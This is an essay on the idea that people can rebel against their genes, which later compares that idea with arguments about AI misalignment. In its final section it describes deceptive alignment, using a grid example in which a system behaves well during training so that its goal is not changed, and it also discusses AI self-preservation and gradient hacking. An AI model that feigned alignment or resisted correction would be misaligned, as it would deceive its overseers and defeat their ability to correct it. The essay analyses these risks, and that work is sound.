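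Genes in the same genome share interests less when it comes to helping relatives. Suppose a woman could have one fewer child so that her half-sister, who has the same mother and a different father, could raise three more. By Hamilton's rule her genes would lose overall, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than 1. But 0.25 is an average. A gene she got from her mother has a one-in-two chance of being in the half-sister, so its gain is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1. A gene she got from her father gains nothing, because the half-sister has a different father.

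Most genes work the same way whichever parent they came from, so selection acts on them according to the average of the two cases. A few are *imprinted*, meaning they are active only when they come from the mother, or only when they come from the father. A maternally active gene that encouraged the sacrifice could spread, and one of the cases Scott and West modelled was an imprinted gene for helping. If the woman refuses to help, she acts in the interest of most of her genome and against that of a small part of it. It would be strange to call her a rebel whether she refuses or agrees. Conflicts like this limit the claim that people defy "their genes", which is clearest when an action leaves nearly all of a person's genes with fewer copies.

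### The fiftieth-anniversary dispute

The argument about Dawkins's language resumed in 2026, when *The Selfish Gene* turned fifty. Andrew Brown, writing in the Church Times, returned to the meaning of the words. The gene in the title is a theoretical unit that biologists can count from one generation to the next, and Dawkins thought his account might hold on planets where heredity did not involve DNA.

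The historian Nathaniel Comfort went further in *Nature*. In passages that Coyne quotes, Comfort objected that the gene's-eye view is deterministic and portrays organisms as passive, and he thought it implied that traits such as aggression are hard-wired. He recommended books that take a broader view of biology. Coyne took this as support for the "extended evolutionary synthesis", a proposal to rebuild evolutionary theory around processes such as chemical changes to DNA during life, flexible development, and *niche construction*, in which organisms change their surroundings, as beavers do by building dams.

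Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, replied that these discoveries add to the existing theory without overturning it. A chemical change to DNA, for example, matters to evolution only if the changed DNA leaves more copies than unchanged DNA, and biologists know of almost no lasting evolutionary change that began this way. He accepted the charge of passivity, writing that organisms do influence which genes spread, but through behaviour that is itself a product of genes. He also accepted determinism, apart from possible quantum effects on mutation.

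Comfort's criticism does little to weaken the idea of rebellion. Dawkins had denied that inherited traits must be fixed, and his chapter on the gene machine left many decisions to brains. If organisms are even more active and flexible than he allowed, independent goals become easier to explain. Niche construction does complicate the view of people as products of their genes, because people also build the surroundings in which selection acts on their descendants' genes. A generation that opens contraceptive clinics changes which alleles will do well in the next, but a woman who uses a clinic and has no children still leaves fewer copies of her own alleles.

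Coyne's answer leaves room for rebellion, though it looks more threatening because a passive vehicle doesn't sound like something that could rebel. "Passive" here means only that an organism's behaviour has causes, including its genes. The surgeon's decision has causes too, and some of them may well be genetic. It can still conflict with what would spread her genes, whether or not she could have decided otherwise.

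## Can a creature built by genes override them, and should it?

Dawkins claimed more than that a person's decisions can conflict with the genes' interest. He closed the original edition of *The Selfish Gene* by telling readers that they have "the power to defy the selfish genes of our birth", along with any selfish memes from their upbringing. The argument takes up barely a page and goes roughly like this:

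1. Genes and memes have no foresight. A version that spreads faster now will replace its rivals, even if everyone ends up worse off.
2. People can imagine the future, so they can see when giving up something now would pay later.
3. They can also talk to each other and find ways of keeping to a plan.
4. What they foresee and agree on can change what they do, even when an inherited desire or a childhood belief pushes them the other way.
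5. People can therefore turn against both their genes and their memes.

Dawkins took it for granted that foresight can change behaviour in this way, and critics have attacked that assumption from several directions.

### A conspiracy of doves

Dawkins took his example of foresight from an earlier chapter, about animals that compete for something such as food. A "hawk" fights until it wins or is badly hurt. A "dove" only makes threats, and runs away if attacked. Dawkins gave 50 points for winning, 0 for losing, −100 for a serious injury and −10 for wasting time on a long exchange of threats. When two doves meet, one gets 50 − 10 = 40 and the other gets −10, an average of 15. Two hawks average (50 − 100) ÷ 2 = −25. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 50 and the dove gets 0.

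In a population of doves, everyone averages 15. But a single hawk among them would get 50 every time, so hawks would multiply. If *h* is the share of hawks, the two types do equally well when

−25*h* + 50(1 − *h*) = 15(1 − *h*)

This gives *h* = 7/12, and everyone then averages 15 × 5/12 = 6.25, less than half of what the doves used to get. Natural selection can't bring back a population of only doves, because any hawk that turned dove would do no better. People could notice that they would all gain from a "conspiracy of doves" and agree to punish anyone who broke it.

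This shows what foresight can do, but it is an odd example of rebellion. The points stand for success in passing on genes, so the members of the pact pass on more of their genes than they would without it. They have only overcome selection's inability to plan. Dawkins himself described such pacts as serving people's long-term selfish interests. He hoped people were also capable of disinterested altruism, but said he would not argue the case.

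Celibate priests are a better example of people overriding their genes. A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but Dawkins suggested that a meme for it could spread if unmarried priests had more time to influence boys. A boy who becomes a priest as a result will probably leave fewer copies of his genes. But he may only be following a meme, which is why Dawkins wanted people to be able to resist memes too.

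### If genes built the robot, what is left to rebel?

In *Not in Our Genes* (1984), the neuroscientist Steven Rose, the psychologist Leon Kamin and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that Dawkins and Wilson had no grounds for ending so hopefully. If genes build the brain and the brain produces behaviour, then spite and crime are products of biology like any other behaviour, and it is hard to see how anyone can be responsible for them. Rose and his colleagues thought Dawkins and Wilson had avoided this conclusion by invoking a free will that could overrule the genes. They called this a return to Descartes, who believed the mind was a different substance from the body.

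Steven Rose still found the matter puzzling almost thirty years later. *In the Pink* (Rose and Rose, 2013), an extract from a book he wrote with the sociologist Hilary Rose, remarks that none of the theorists it criticises, including Pinker and Wilson, seems to think people must obey their genes. Dawkins had called survival machines "lumbering robots", yet these robots could apparently escape their genes' control.

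Dawkins replied, in the notes he added to the 1989 edition, that only his critics thought he was a genetic determinist. A gene can have a statistical influence on behaviour, making some action more likely, while other influences modify, override or reverse that influence. He gave the example of sexual desire. Rose and his colleagues, he presumed, agreed that it had evolved and so had been influenced by genes, but also managed to curb it when they had to. Curbing it doesn't require a soul. "We, that is our brains," he wrote, are separate and independent enough from our genes to rebel against them.

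The fact that genes influence behaviour only statistically is weaker evidence that people can override them than Dawkins suggested. If a gene raises a man's chance of starting a fight this year from 10 to 12 per cent, most men with the gene still won't start one. But some of them will have stayed peaceful only because they were ill or nobody annoyed them, not because they resisted the gene's influence.

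Dawkins's remark about brains is his real answer to the charge of dualism. Parents teach their daughter to talk, and at fifteen she uses that language to tell them they are wrong about religion. Her ability to argue came from them, but what she says also depends on her friends, her reading and her own thinking. Likewise, genes build a brain that can learn, and what it learns can lead a person to act against an inherited desire. This process is entirely physical, so the charge fails. Dawkins did not settle whether people are responsible for their crimes, but that question is equally hard for someone who thinks upbringing causes crime.

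Dawkins inferred too much from contraception. He wrote that people already rebel against their genes in a small way whenever they use it, and that there was no reason why they should not rebel in a large way too. But contraception is easy because it lets people have the sex they want. Caring as much about a stranger's child as about their own would require them to act against a very strong desire, so the use of contraception doesn't show how many people could do it.

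### Is kindness only a veneer?

The primatologist Frans de Waal objected to the picture of human nature behind the call to rebel. In *Morality and the Social Instincts* (2005), lectures he gave at Princeton in 2003, he argued for continuity between people and other primates and against what he called "Veneer Theory". In the National Humanities Center's *Morals without God?* (2010), he described this theory as the belief that morality is a thin veneer "over a cauldron of nasty tendencies", and said he had been fighting it since 1996.

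In *Primates, philosophers and the biological basis of morality*, a review of the book that grew out of the lectures, Pigliucci (2007) reports that de Waal blamed Huxley above all, and also cited Freud, George Williams and Dawkins. De Waal complained that none of them explained how one species had risen above its own biology. His evidence came mostly from monkeys and apes. Some rhesus monkeys stopped pulling a chain that gave them food once they realized it also gave another monkey an electric shock. Chimpanzees were more likely to share food with those who had groomed them earlier. Capuchin monkeys often refused a reward after seeing a neighbour get a better one.

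The complaint is unfair to Huxley, who traced conscience to family affection and a tendency to take on other people's feelings. According to Pigliucci, the philosopher Philip Kitcher suspected that veneer theory was a straw man and that all the interesting positions lay between it and its opposite. De Waal accepted that kin selection and the exchange of favours explain how moral tendencies began, so he and Dawkins largely agree on the genetics.

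But the monkeys do cast doubt on Dawkins's claim that pure, disinterested altruism "has no place in nature". A monkey that goes hungry to avoid hurting another seems to care about the other monkey. Its genes may still benefit, because monkeys usually live among relatives and partners who can return a favour. So his claim holds only if "disinterested" altruism means altruism that selection could not favour, and most people would not understand the word that way.

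If de Waal is right, inherited sympathy can oppose inherited greed, which is a better answer to Rose and his colleagues than an appeal to free will. It also means that fewer acts count as rebellion, because a woman who gives her lunch to a hungry colleague out of sympathy may be doing what her genes prepared her to do.

An essay in The New York Review of Books makes the related complaint that Dawkins's call to rebel assumes a break between humans and other animals that Darwin did not recognise. But the call doesn't have to assume such a break. Humans are the only animals that cook, and nobody thinks that this requires a break in evolution. Gradual changes in memory, language and imagination could also have produced an ability to rebel that no other living species has. Dawkins didn't show that only humans have this ability, but Darwin's theory doesn't rule that out.

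### How long is the leash?

Even a creature that can defy its genes may be able to do so only within limits. In *On Human Nature* (1978), E. O. Wilson asked whether cultural evolution could ever completely replace genetic evolution. He thought not, because "the genes hold culture on a leash". He wrote that the leash was very long, but that the effects of people's values on the human gene pool would inevitably constrain those values. He thought that slave societies tend to fail partly because enslaved people keep behaving like human beings rather than slave ants. He considered a less sexist society possible, but Rose and Rose note that he expected it to lose some "efficiency".

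The ecologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd agreed in *Not by Genes Alone* (2005) that there is a leash, but compared culture to a big, clever and independent dog. On any walk, they wrote, it is hard to tell who is leading whom. Milk drinking is a case where culture led. Most mammals, including most people, lose the ability to digest the sugar in milk after weaning. But where people began keeping herds and drinking the milk, this custom favored alleles that preserve the ability, and those alleles became common.

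Ralph Burhoe, founding editor of the religion and science journal *Zygon*, expected culture to stay closer to the genes. *On "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective" by George C. Williams* (Burhoe, 1988) compares culture and genes to termites and the microbes in their guts, which can't live without each other. Culture exists in people's brains, so a culture that ruined its hosts would disappear with them. If a culture requires soldiers to risk their lives, it must on average make up for the genetic cost, for instance through honours and support for their families.

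Williams disagreed in his *Reply to Comments on "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective"* (1988). He pointed out that if a meme passes between people faster than they reproduce, its spread hardly depends on whether they leave descendants. Cigarette smoking spread around the world this way, even though it killed many people. A celibate order can persist in the same way. If 100 monks each persuade an average of 1.2 boys to join, the next generation will have 120 monks and the one after that 144, though none of them has children.

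A celibate group, however, needs other people to have children. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century and relied on converts and adopted children. When these became scarce, the sect shrank, and only a handful of Shakers remain. Individual members could still stay celibate until they died. Wilson's claim that genes hold culture on a leash is therefore much more convincing about which values can last for centuries in a whole population than about what one person can decide to do.

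The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy was less hopeful about the individual. In *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature* (1988), she doubted that anyone could devise a widely acceptable morality free of our evolutionary past. She asked why we admire people for nurturing children but not tadpoles, and why killing a person is a crime when cutting down scarce oaks is just business. She wrote that even the part of her that wanted to overcome her nature was partly a product of nature. She did not deny that people could rebel, but she thought that few could keep it up for long and that the rest of us would regard them with "wonder, puzzlement, and occasionally admiration".

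That seems a fair guess about numbers, but it doesn't show that anyone's values must stay within the usual limits, because some people do spend their lives protecting trees.

### Is there anybody to rebel?

The psychologist Susan Blackmore extended Dawkins's idea of memes and concluded that he was wrong to end *The Selfish Gene* by saying we can rebel against our replicators. In *The Meme Machine* (1999), she argued that the self is an illusion created by memes. Ideas spread better when people identify with them, saying "I believe this" or "I want that", so these ideas collect around the word "I" and form what she called a *selfplex*. In her view, there is no inner person behind the selfplex who could choose between genes and memes. A man who abandons his parents' church has not defied his memes, because other memes have displaced the old ones. Her book ends by saying that we are free because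 "there is no one to rebel".

This is a serious objection to anyone who thinks of the rebel as a ghost inside the robot. But Dawkins had written "we, that is our brains", and a brain doesn't need a ghost to change its own course. A committee can reverse last year's decision because its members discuss the matter and are persuaded, without any hidden extra member. Strong evaluation, in which people judge some of their desires by others, can work the same way. The man's desires all came from somewhere, but it doesn't follow that his three years of thinking about his parents' church played no part in his leaving it.

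Blackmore later asked Stanovich why reason should take the side of the human being if there is no inner self. Someone might prefer the ecosystem, great works of science, or even human genes. The best answer is probably that people, unlike genes, can be happy or miserable. This is a reason to put a woman's welfare before the spread of her genes, but not before the welfare of her neighbour, who can also be happy or miserable.

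### Singer's escalator

The philosopher Peter Singer thought that reasoning itself leads people towards this kind of impartiality. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compared beginning to reason with stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight, because people who take the first step can't know where they will end up.

The argument starts with disputes inside a small group. Suppose a hunter wants a larger share of the meat. "Because I like meat" won't persuade anybody, so he says that those who took part in the hunt should get more. His rival, who also hunted, can use that rule against him. To defend himself in public, he has to give reasons that others could accept, in which he counts as just one member of the group. Then somebody asks why those reasons should apply only within the group, since a stranger from across the river gets just as hungry. Plato went part of the way when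 he urged Athenians to consider the welfare of all Greeks.

Selection could favour the first part of this process, because a man who argues well in his own village may get more meat, but it need not favour the rest. Pigliucci reports that Singer later compared reasoning to arithmetic. Counting is useful, but it leads by logical steps to higher mathematics, which does nothing for survival. A herder who can count her goats can also see that there is no largest number, since she could always add one more goat, even if none of her ancestors gained from knowing this.

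Reasoning settles less in ethics than it does in arithmetic. The rule "everyone should put their own family first" applies to everybody, and a person could defend it in public without contradiction. De Waal held something like it. Pigliucci quotes him as writing that "loyalty is a moral duty", and that we *ought* to favour those closest to us. So a person can reason carefully and still get off Singer's escalator well before he does. People can also accept an argument and not act on it, as many smokers do.

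Singer cited people who give blood to strangers as evidence that human altruism goes beyond anything selection could favour. Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, replied that such donors are responding to public appeals and are, biologically, victims of manipulation, like someone who makes sacrifices for a tyrant. Selection can favour skill in getting altruism out of others, though not true altruism itself.

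That may explain why appeals work, but it doesn't show that a donor who heard one was unable to think about it. Blood donation is also a weak example because donors give up so little. Some people give a kidney to a stranger they will never meet. The operation does their own bodies no good, and they usually have to persuade doctors that they have thought it over. Few people do this, but Singer's claim that reasoning *can* lead people beyond what selection favoured doesn't require many.

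### Williams's case against nature

The ability to defy one's genes is no reason to do it. A man is also able to burn down his own house.

Williams, whose definition of a gene Dawkins had adopted, thought there was a reason to override our genes. Huxley had called the cosmic process morally indifferent. Williams found this much too mild, and attributed its mildness partly to the English habit of understatement. He considered natural selection immoral because he saw it as a process "for maximizing short-sighted selfishness".

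He filled pages with examples. In a monkey that Hrdy studied, a male that takes over a group of females tries to kill their unweaned infants, because a mother who stops nursing becomes fertile again sooner. She then accepts the killer as the father of her next infant. An observer of black eagles recorded hundreds of attacks by a larger chick on a smaller one over three days, until the smaller one died. Williams also noted that people who watch a wild animal population for a thousand hours usually record a death from fighting between neighbours. Houston, then apparently the most murderous big city in America, had 0.0003 murders per person per year. Anyone following ten residents for three centuries could expect to see

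10 × 300 × 0.0003 = 0.9

murders. A thousand hours spent watching a hundred animals at once comes to only about eleven animal-years, against 3,000 person-years in Houston, so the contrast is enormous even if the comparison is rough.

Kindness among animals did not change his mind. He attributed it to favouring relatives, exchanging favours or one animal manipulating another, and thought none of these especially admirable. He thought selection between whole groups would be no improvement, because groups would succeed by driving other groups to extinction, and he saw no reason to think genocide better than murder.

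Williams condemned nature for its effects, without thinking that it meant any harm. He compared his position to that of pacifists, who call war immoral because of what it regularly does to people, whoever started it. He also thought the enemy's great weakness was its stupidity, since selection can't foresee how people will use the abilities it produces. We now turn doorknobs with hands that evolved for swinging through trees. In the same way, he argued, people can use abilities that evolved for petty intrigue to examine a politician's promises or to help strangers.

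The biologist Gunther Stent objected that rebelling against one's own genes is a contradiction. Williams answered that people do it whenever they dye their hair or have their tonsils out. Both acts change something that genes helped to produce, but they are poor examples of rebellion because they may also help the person's genes spread. A man who dyes his grey hair may find a wife sooner, and a child without infected tonsils may live longer. Williams made a better argument when he pointed out that a person's particular combination of genes arises once, in what he called a lottery, and breaks up again in the next generation. He concluded that the long-term spread of those genes is no concern of the person who happens to carry them, so he saw "no conceivable justification" for serving it.

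### The replies

*Zygon* printed four comments with the essay. In one of them, *Response to Williams*, the philosopher Michael Ruse (1988) pointed out that the human moral sense evolved too, which creates a dilemma for Williams. If whatever selection produces is bad, we can't trust the moral sense that tells us to condemn nature. If the moral sense is an exception, something can come from selfish genes and still be good, which contradicts one of Williams's main premises.

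Williams replied that morality is "an accidental capability", which selection produced by mistake and normally works against. His position is consistent, because a bad process can produce a good result. But anyone who holds it has to judge morality by some standard other than its origin, which is most of what Ruse wanted Williams to admit.

Williams and Ruse also argued about whether a rattlesnake's bite differs morally from a lightning strike. Williams had written that it does, because the snake's fangs are weapons. Ruse disagreed, since a snake that strikes blindly is no more to blame than the lightning. Williams insisted that the fangs are designed for killing, even though selection designed them and not a person. He was right about the fangs, but a child who dies of a snakebite has not suffered a greater wrong than a child killed by lightning. Pain and death are bad in both cases, and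 the difference in design only affects how to prevent them.

Ruse thought that morality is an adaptation that makes us social, a kind of game our genes lock us into playing, and that it needs no further justification. His account may explain why people care about right and wrong, but a man who could cheat a stranger undetected learns nothing from it about whether he should.

In *Befriending an Amoral Nature* (1988), the theologian John Cobb argued against Williams that love of one's relatives is not evil in itself, and that people should try to extend the feeling of kinship to the whole human race. Williams answered that kin selection also favours neglecting stepchildren. Both can be right, since a stepfather may begin with less feeling for the child than a father would have and still learn to love her by treating her as his own.

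Burhoe went furthest in the other direction, arguing that the so-called selfishness of genes is only the faithful copying of information, that life could not continue without it, and that it is therefore good. He thought people had no need to fight nature, because "cosmic law made us and we are on its side". But faithful copying can be necessary for life in general and still do terrible harm in a particular case. The smallpox virus copied itself faithfully for thousands of years, and hardly anyone regrets its eradication.

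### Neither obedience nor defiance

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, whom Pigliucci quotes, noticed that writers on morality tend to pass without explanation from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be. Two opposite arguments about genes both do this:

- Natural selection favoured this behaviour, so people ought to do it.
- Natural selection favoured this behaviour, so people ought not to do it.

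Williams saw that it is a mistake to call something right because selection favoured it, but he came close to the opposite mistake when he proposed that what is, in the biological world, "normally ought not". Selection favoured both a monkey mother's defence of her infant and the male's attempt to kill it, so that fact can't make one right and the other wrong. If we add the premise that killing infants is wrong, we can condemn infanticide among people without knowing how it evolved.

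Hrdy's baboon example shows how little guidance such facts provide. Male baboons form friendships with particular females, and a male may attack a female who has challenged one of his friends. His friend would see him as loyal, and the victim would see him as vindictive and dangerous. We could fully explain how the behaviour evolved and still not know which female to agree with.

Knowing where a feeling came from can still be useful. Singer argued that if an intuition has a biological origin, we should be less willing to treat it as a self-evident moral truth. A manager who feels sure that his nephew is the best candidate for a job should remember that people evolved to favour their relatives, and ask someone else to read the applications. The evolutionary explanation gives him a reason to check his judgement but doesn't show whether it is correct, and the nephew may really be the best candidate.

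Williams therefore had good grounds for denying that people owe their genes anything, but much weaker grounds for adding that there is "every reason to rebel" against any tendency to serve them. Feeding one's baby serves one's genes. A father who let his baby starve would be defying his genes, but nobody should admire him for it. The surgeon who is deciding whether to have a child can consider how much she wants one, what it would do to her work and whether she could look after it well. The effect on the frequency of her alleles is not a reason for or against having the child.

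## Which claims about AI misalignment were already present

Williams used the facts about people and their genes to argue that people owe their genes nothing. Several writers on AI use the same facts to warn developers. Natural selection favoured traits that led our ancestors to have children, but people invented contraception to avoid having them. Developers who train an AI system to be helpful might likewise end up with one that has other aims.

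Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the biology in two 2007 essays, *Thou Art Godshatter* and *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, now on the website Read the Sequences. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applied it to AI. Yudkowsky listed the dangers he expected from very capable systems in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He and Nate Soares then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its online supplement includes a page on why training may not fix an AI's aims and another titled *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*.

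Developers train such a system rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They run a *neural network*, a program with up to billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, on examples and score the results. A procedure called *gradient descent* then shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and the process repeats many times. In the comparison with biology, training stands for natural selection and the network for a brain. Hubinger and colleagues called the comparison "an evocative analogy" and did not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

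In the table below, "stated" means that an earlier author made the claim about organisms or an imagined machine, and "partly" means that the author made only part of it. The grades show how much of each claim earlier writers made, not whether the claim is true of AI.

| Claim | AI version | Closest earlier passage | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers must set policy beforehand | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019: after training, what a system does no longer depends on the training goal | Dawkins, 1976: genes, like chess programmers, can only prepare the machine in advance | Stated |
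| Selecting for an outcome does not make it the system's aim | Yudkowsky for MIRI, 2022: training hard on an exact target does not put that target inside the system | Tooby and Cosmides, 1990 and 1992: organisms run adaptations and do not pursue fitness | Stated |
| Stand-in rewards fail in new conditions | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019: a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training | Schopenhauer, 1844, on the blowfly; Dawkins, 1976, on saccharine | Stated |
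| An optimising process can build a planner | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019: training can produce a system that searches for plans itself | Dawkins, 1976: selection built brains that simulate the future | Stated |
| Greater ability widens the gap | Yudkowsky for MIRI, 2022: abilities carry over to new conditions better than intended goals do | Dawkins, 1976: brains took over more decisions as they developed | Partly |
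| Reflection changes given goals | Yudkowsky and Soares in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, 2025: an AI will revise its preferences by its own standards, not ours | Schopenhauer, 1844, on asceticism; Stanovich, 2004, on strong evaluation | Stated |
| Capable systems seek power or resist correction | Yudkowsky for MIRI, 2022: almost any goal is a reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down | Dennett, 1987: the robot competes for energy and allies | Partly |
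| Systems feign good behaviour in training | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019: a system may behave well so that nobody changes its goal | None | Absent |
| The makers lose everything | Yudkowsky for MIRI, 2022: a misaligned system that is capable enough kills everyone | Dennett, 1987: the robot may destroy itself, and the sleeper with it | Partly |

### Aims, rewards and planners

The earlier and later writers agree closely about setting policy in advance, but *AGI Ruin* also contains a harsher version of the claim. Yudkowsky argued that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", because if a dangerously capable system goes wrong, nobody will be left to try again. Dawkins's chapter has no such argument about final failure, since genes get another try with every birth, and his own argument depends on delay. Dennett's thought experiment comes closer, because the sleeper builds one robot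 and never wakes up if it fails her, but he drew no lesson from that.

The claim that selecting a system for an outcome doesn't make that outcome the system's aim is almost the same in both literatures. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* cites Tooby and Cosmides for this claim and compares a taste bud to a cross-head screwdriver. The designer meant the screwdriver to turn screws, but that purpose was in the designer's mind, and the tool won't reshape itself to fit a slotted screw.

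Yudkowsky and Soares added some light-hearted evidence in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They asked people online to imagine paying $1 so that a million children, born next year to willing parents, would each carry one of the payer's chromosomes. About 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents refused. Yudkowsky and Soares equated the offer with having 21,739 children, by dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a parent passes on only 23 to each child, so the right figure is

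1,000,000 ÷ 23 ≈ 43,500 children

Only 30 per cent accepted at a price of $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares warned against taking the poll seriously, since the respondents were unrepresentative and some may have distrusted the "shady superbeing" making the offer. Still, anyone whose main aim was to spread their genes would have paid.

Hubinger and colleagues used a maze to illustrate how stand-in rewards fail. Developers reward a system for reaching doors, and every door in training happens to be red. The system may learn to seek either doors or red things, and its training scores will be the same either way. If it is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may go straight to the red objects. Saccharin is a similar case, since it tastes sweet but isn't sugar.

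They also explained why a stand-in might work better than the real goal, even in training. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers her chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Dawkins gave a similar reason for his list of rewards, which means the genes don't have to specify a great many detailed rules.

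The match on planners is better than it first appears. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches among possible actions or plans for those that score well by a standard represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did all the searching. The steam-engine governor doesn't meet the definition either, although Dawkins said it had a goal. Dawkins's example of a general who tries out plans with toy tanks does meet it, as does anyone who imagines the results of several choices.

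They also offered a simple model of when training will produce a planner. Suppose that the training process can do a total amount of searching *P*, and that the world contains *N* kinds of situation, each calling for different behaviour. The process can spend *f*(*x*) on building a system that does an amount *x* of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. It divides the rest among ready-made responses. The searching that benefits each situation is then

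(*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

Let *P* be 100, and suppose each unit of the system's own searching takes 10 units of *P* to build. With 5 kinds of situation, using all of *P* on ready-made responses gives 100 ÷ 5 = 20, while using it all on a planner gives 10. With 100 kinds, ready-made responses give 1 and the planner still gives 10, so the planner does better when situations are varied enough. Dawkins reached the same conclusion without algebra when he contrasted the polar bear's fixed white coat with an animal that has to judge when to visit a water-hole.

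### Ability and reflection

Dawkins thought brains had become steadily more independent of genes, but he did not claim that cleverer animals serve their genes worse. Cleverness can help an animal's genes, as when a clever fox catches more voles. *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to expect that greater intelligence will widen the gap between what a creature does and what it was selected or trained to do. A creature with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and does worse as a result, but a creature whose goal differs from the intended one suffers no penalty as long as both goals lead to the same behaviour. Training therefore pushes beliefs towards the truth while leaving many possible goals in place. When conditions change, the true beliefs still work, but the goal may no longer produce the intended behaviour. Yudkowsky pointed out that people went on reproducing well enough after they took up farming.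 Their behaviour stopped serving their genes so well only later, when contraception and other inventions arrived in a burst too fast for selection to follow.

Family records support some of this. Birth rates in Europe fell within a few decades, and the small families studied at Uppsala left fewer descendants. But higher individual ability did not lead to fewer children, at least among Swedish conscripts, since men with higher test scores had more. The whole society's technology, schooling and wealth had changed, and Swedes of all abilities shared that change. An AI system might become more capable without any such change around it, and the human case is a weaker guide to that situation.

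Hubinger and colleagues described a different way in which greater ability can make a machine depart from what its designers intended. Their example is a cleaning robot that wants to reduce the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it vacuums up disappears. It cleans very well until it learns enough physics to correct that belief. Dawkins and Dennett had no case quite like this, in which a machine stays useful because of its ignorance. Human reproduction is somewhat similar, since a couple who don't know that sex leads to children can't set out to prevent them.

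The claim about reflection has a much longer history. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people judge their preferences by other preferences they already have. Evolution didn't make us care most about spreading our genes, or make us want to, so thinking harder doesn't lead us to that goal. Stanovich compared people who revise their preferences this way to sailors who stand on some planks of their ship while they replace others.

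Singer thinks reflection leads people towards concern for everyone, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that starts with alien preferences to still have alien ones after reflecting. For example, an AI might have an impulse to explore, like human curiosity. People are fond of their curiosity, but the AI might decide that it can calculate what is worth finding out, and delete the impulse. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that developers' progress in giving an AI humane goals "might be undone in an afternoon".

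The human example isn't enough to support that conclusion, which also assumes that the AI can rewrite itself and that its other preferences will outweigh its humane ones. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people who came to care about slavery after ignoring it, so reflection can also strengthen a weak concern for others. They are right that nothing guarantees this. Reflection also couldn't strengthen concern for people in an AI that had none.

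### Power, pretence and ruin

Dennett's robot looks for energy, spare parts and allies because it needs them to protect the sleeper. The modern argument about power holds that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to stay in operation, and Dennett's example contains the first part. *AGI Ruin* puts the second part as "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the same point in 2008, writing that unless their makers build them otherwise, AIs "will have a strong drive toward self-preservation". The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote his sentence in *The Selfish Machine*.

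The other half, resistance to correction, is missing from the earlier texts. Genes provide no new instructions after conception, and the sleeper can't give any because she is asleep. Nobody tries to change the machine's goal while it is running, so it never has a chance to resist. The hero of Andromeda attacks the computer with an axe, but he didn't design it, and he is trying to destroy it rather than change its goal.

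Boudry and Friederich distinguish the argument about self-preservation from a similar-sounding one about selection. If companies keep copying the AI systems that do well and drop the rest, selection will act on the systems themselves. *The Selfish Machine* is then about an AI in the position of a gene, so the comparison with organisms that rebel against their genes no longer fits.

Feigned obedience is the one claim with no real precedent. Hubinger and colleagues call it *deceptive alignment*, and they explain it with a small grid. The developers want a system to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and they will change its goal if it makes a wrong move in either of the first two runs. If it goes to B immediately, they change it, and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then does as it likes, it reaches B three times.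 The strategy requires three things:

1. The system cares about what happens after its next modification.
2. It knows that training selects for something, and has some idea what.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end.

No fox meets the second condition, but many people do, now that they have read about evolution. Natural selection doesn't alter a living person's desires, however, so people have no modification to avoid. A woman who wanted future generations to inherit her love of music could try to have many children, but this would actually spread her genes, so she would not be pretending to serve them.

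In Schopenhauer's account, nature deceives lovers, so the maker deceives its product rather than the reverse. *Genes did misalignment first* offers a better parallel by comparing genes that cheat when an animal makes eggs or sperm with *gradient hacking*, in which a system influences its own training so that its goal survives. The mouse's *t*-haplotype, for example, persists even though it harms the mouse. But it has no plan, and pretending to share a goal requires a plan.

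The claim that the makers lose everything was partly present, but only in Dennett, whose sleeper dies if the robot destroys itself. Human genes have not been lost, since over eight billion people carry them. *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* argues that humanity is doing "astonishingly well" by natural selection's goals, if those goals include the survival of the species. A reply on the same page argues that the warning for AI still holds, because selection for fitness did not produce creatures that reliably pursue fitness.

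Both points seem correct. The human case is evidence that a product's aims can differ from what selection favoured, but not that the difference is fatal. Still, the survival of human genes gives people only limited reassurance about AI. According to *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an AI that valued goodness only as much as people value genetic fitness would not bring about a particularly good future. An average Swedish couple, with 1.7 children, has done something to spread its genes, but far less than it could have, and usually while pursuing other aims. If an AI cared about people only that much, they might survive but have poor lives.

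### The two groups of makers in Andromeda

The computer in Andromeda may not be misaligned, if misalignment means a departure from the designers' intentions, though the story looks like the closest match of all. People on Earth build a computer they don't understand and it nearly takes over the world, but it may be doing just what the Andromedans designed it to do. The engineers are in much the same position as a company that downloads a program and runs it without knowing that its developers hid hostile instructions inside. The company could avoid this by refusing to run strangers' programs, but that wouldn't prevent misalignment, which can arise even when a program's developers mean well.

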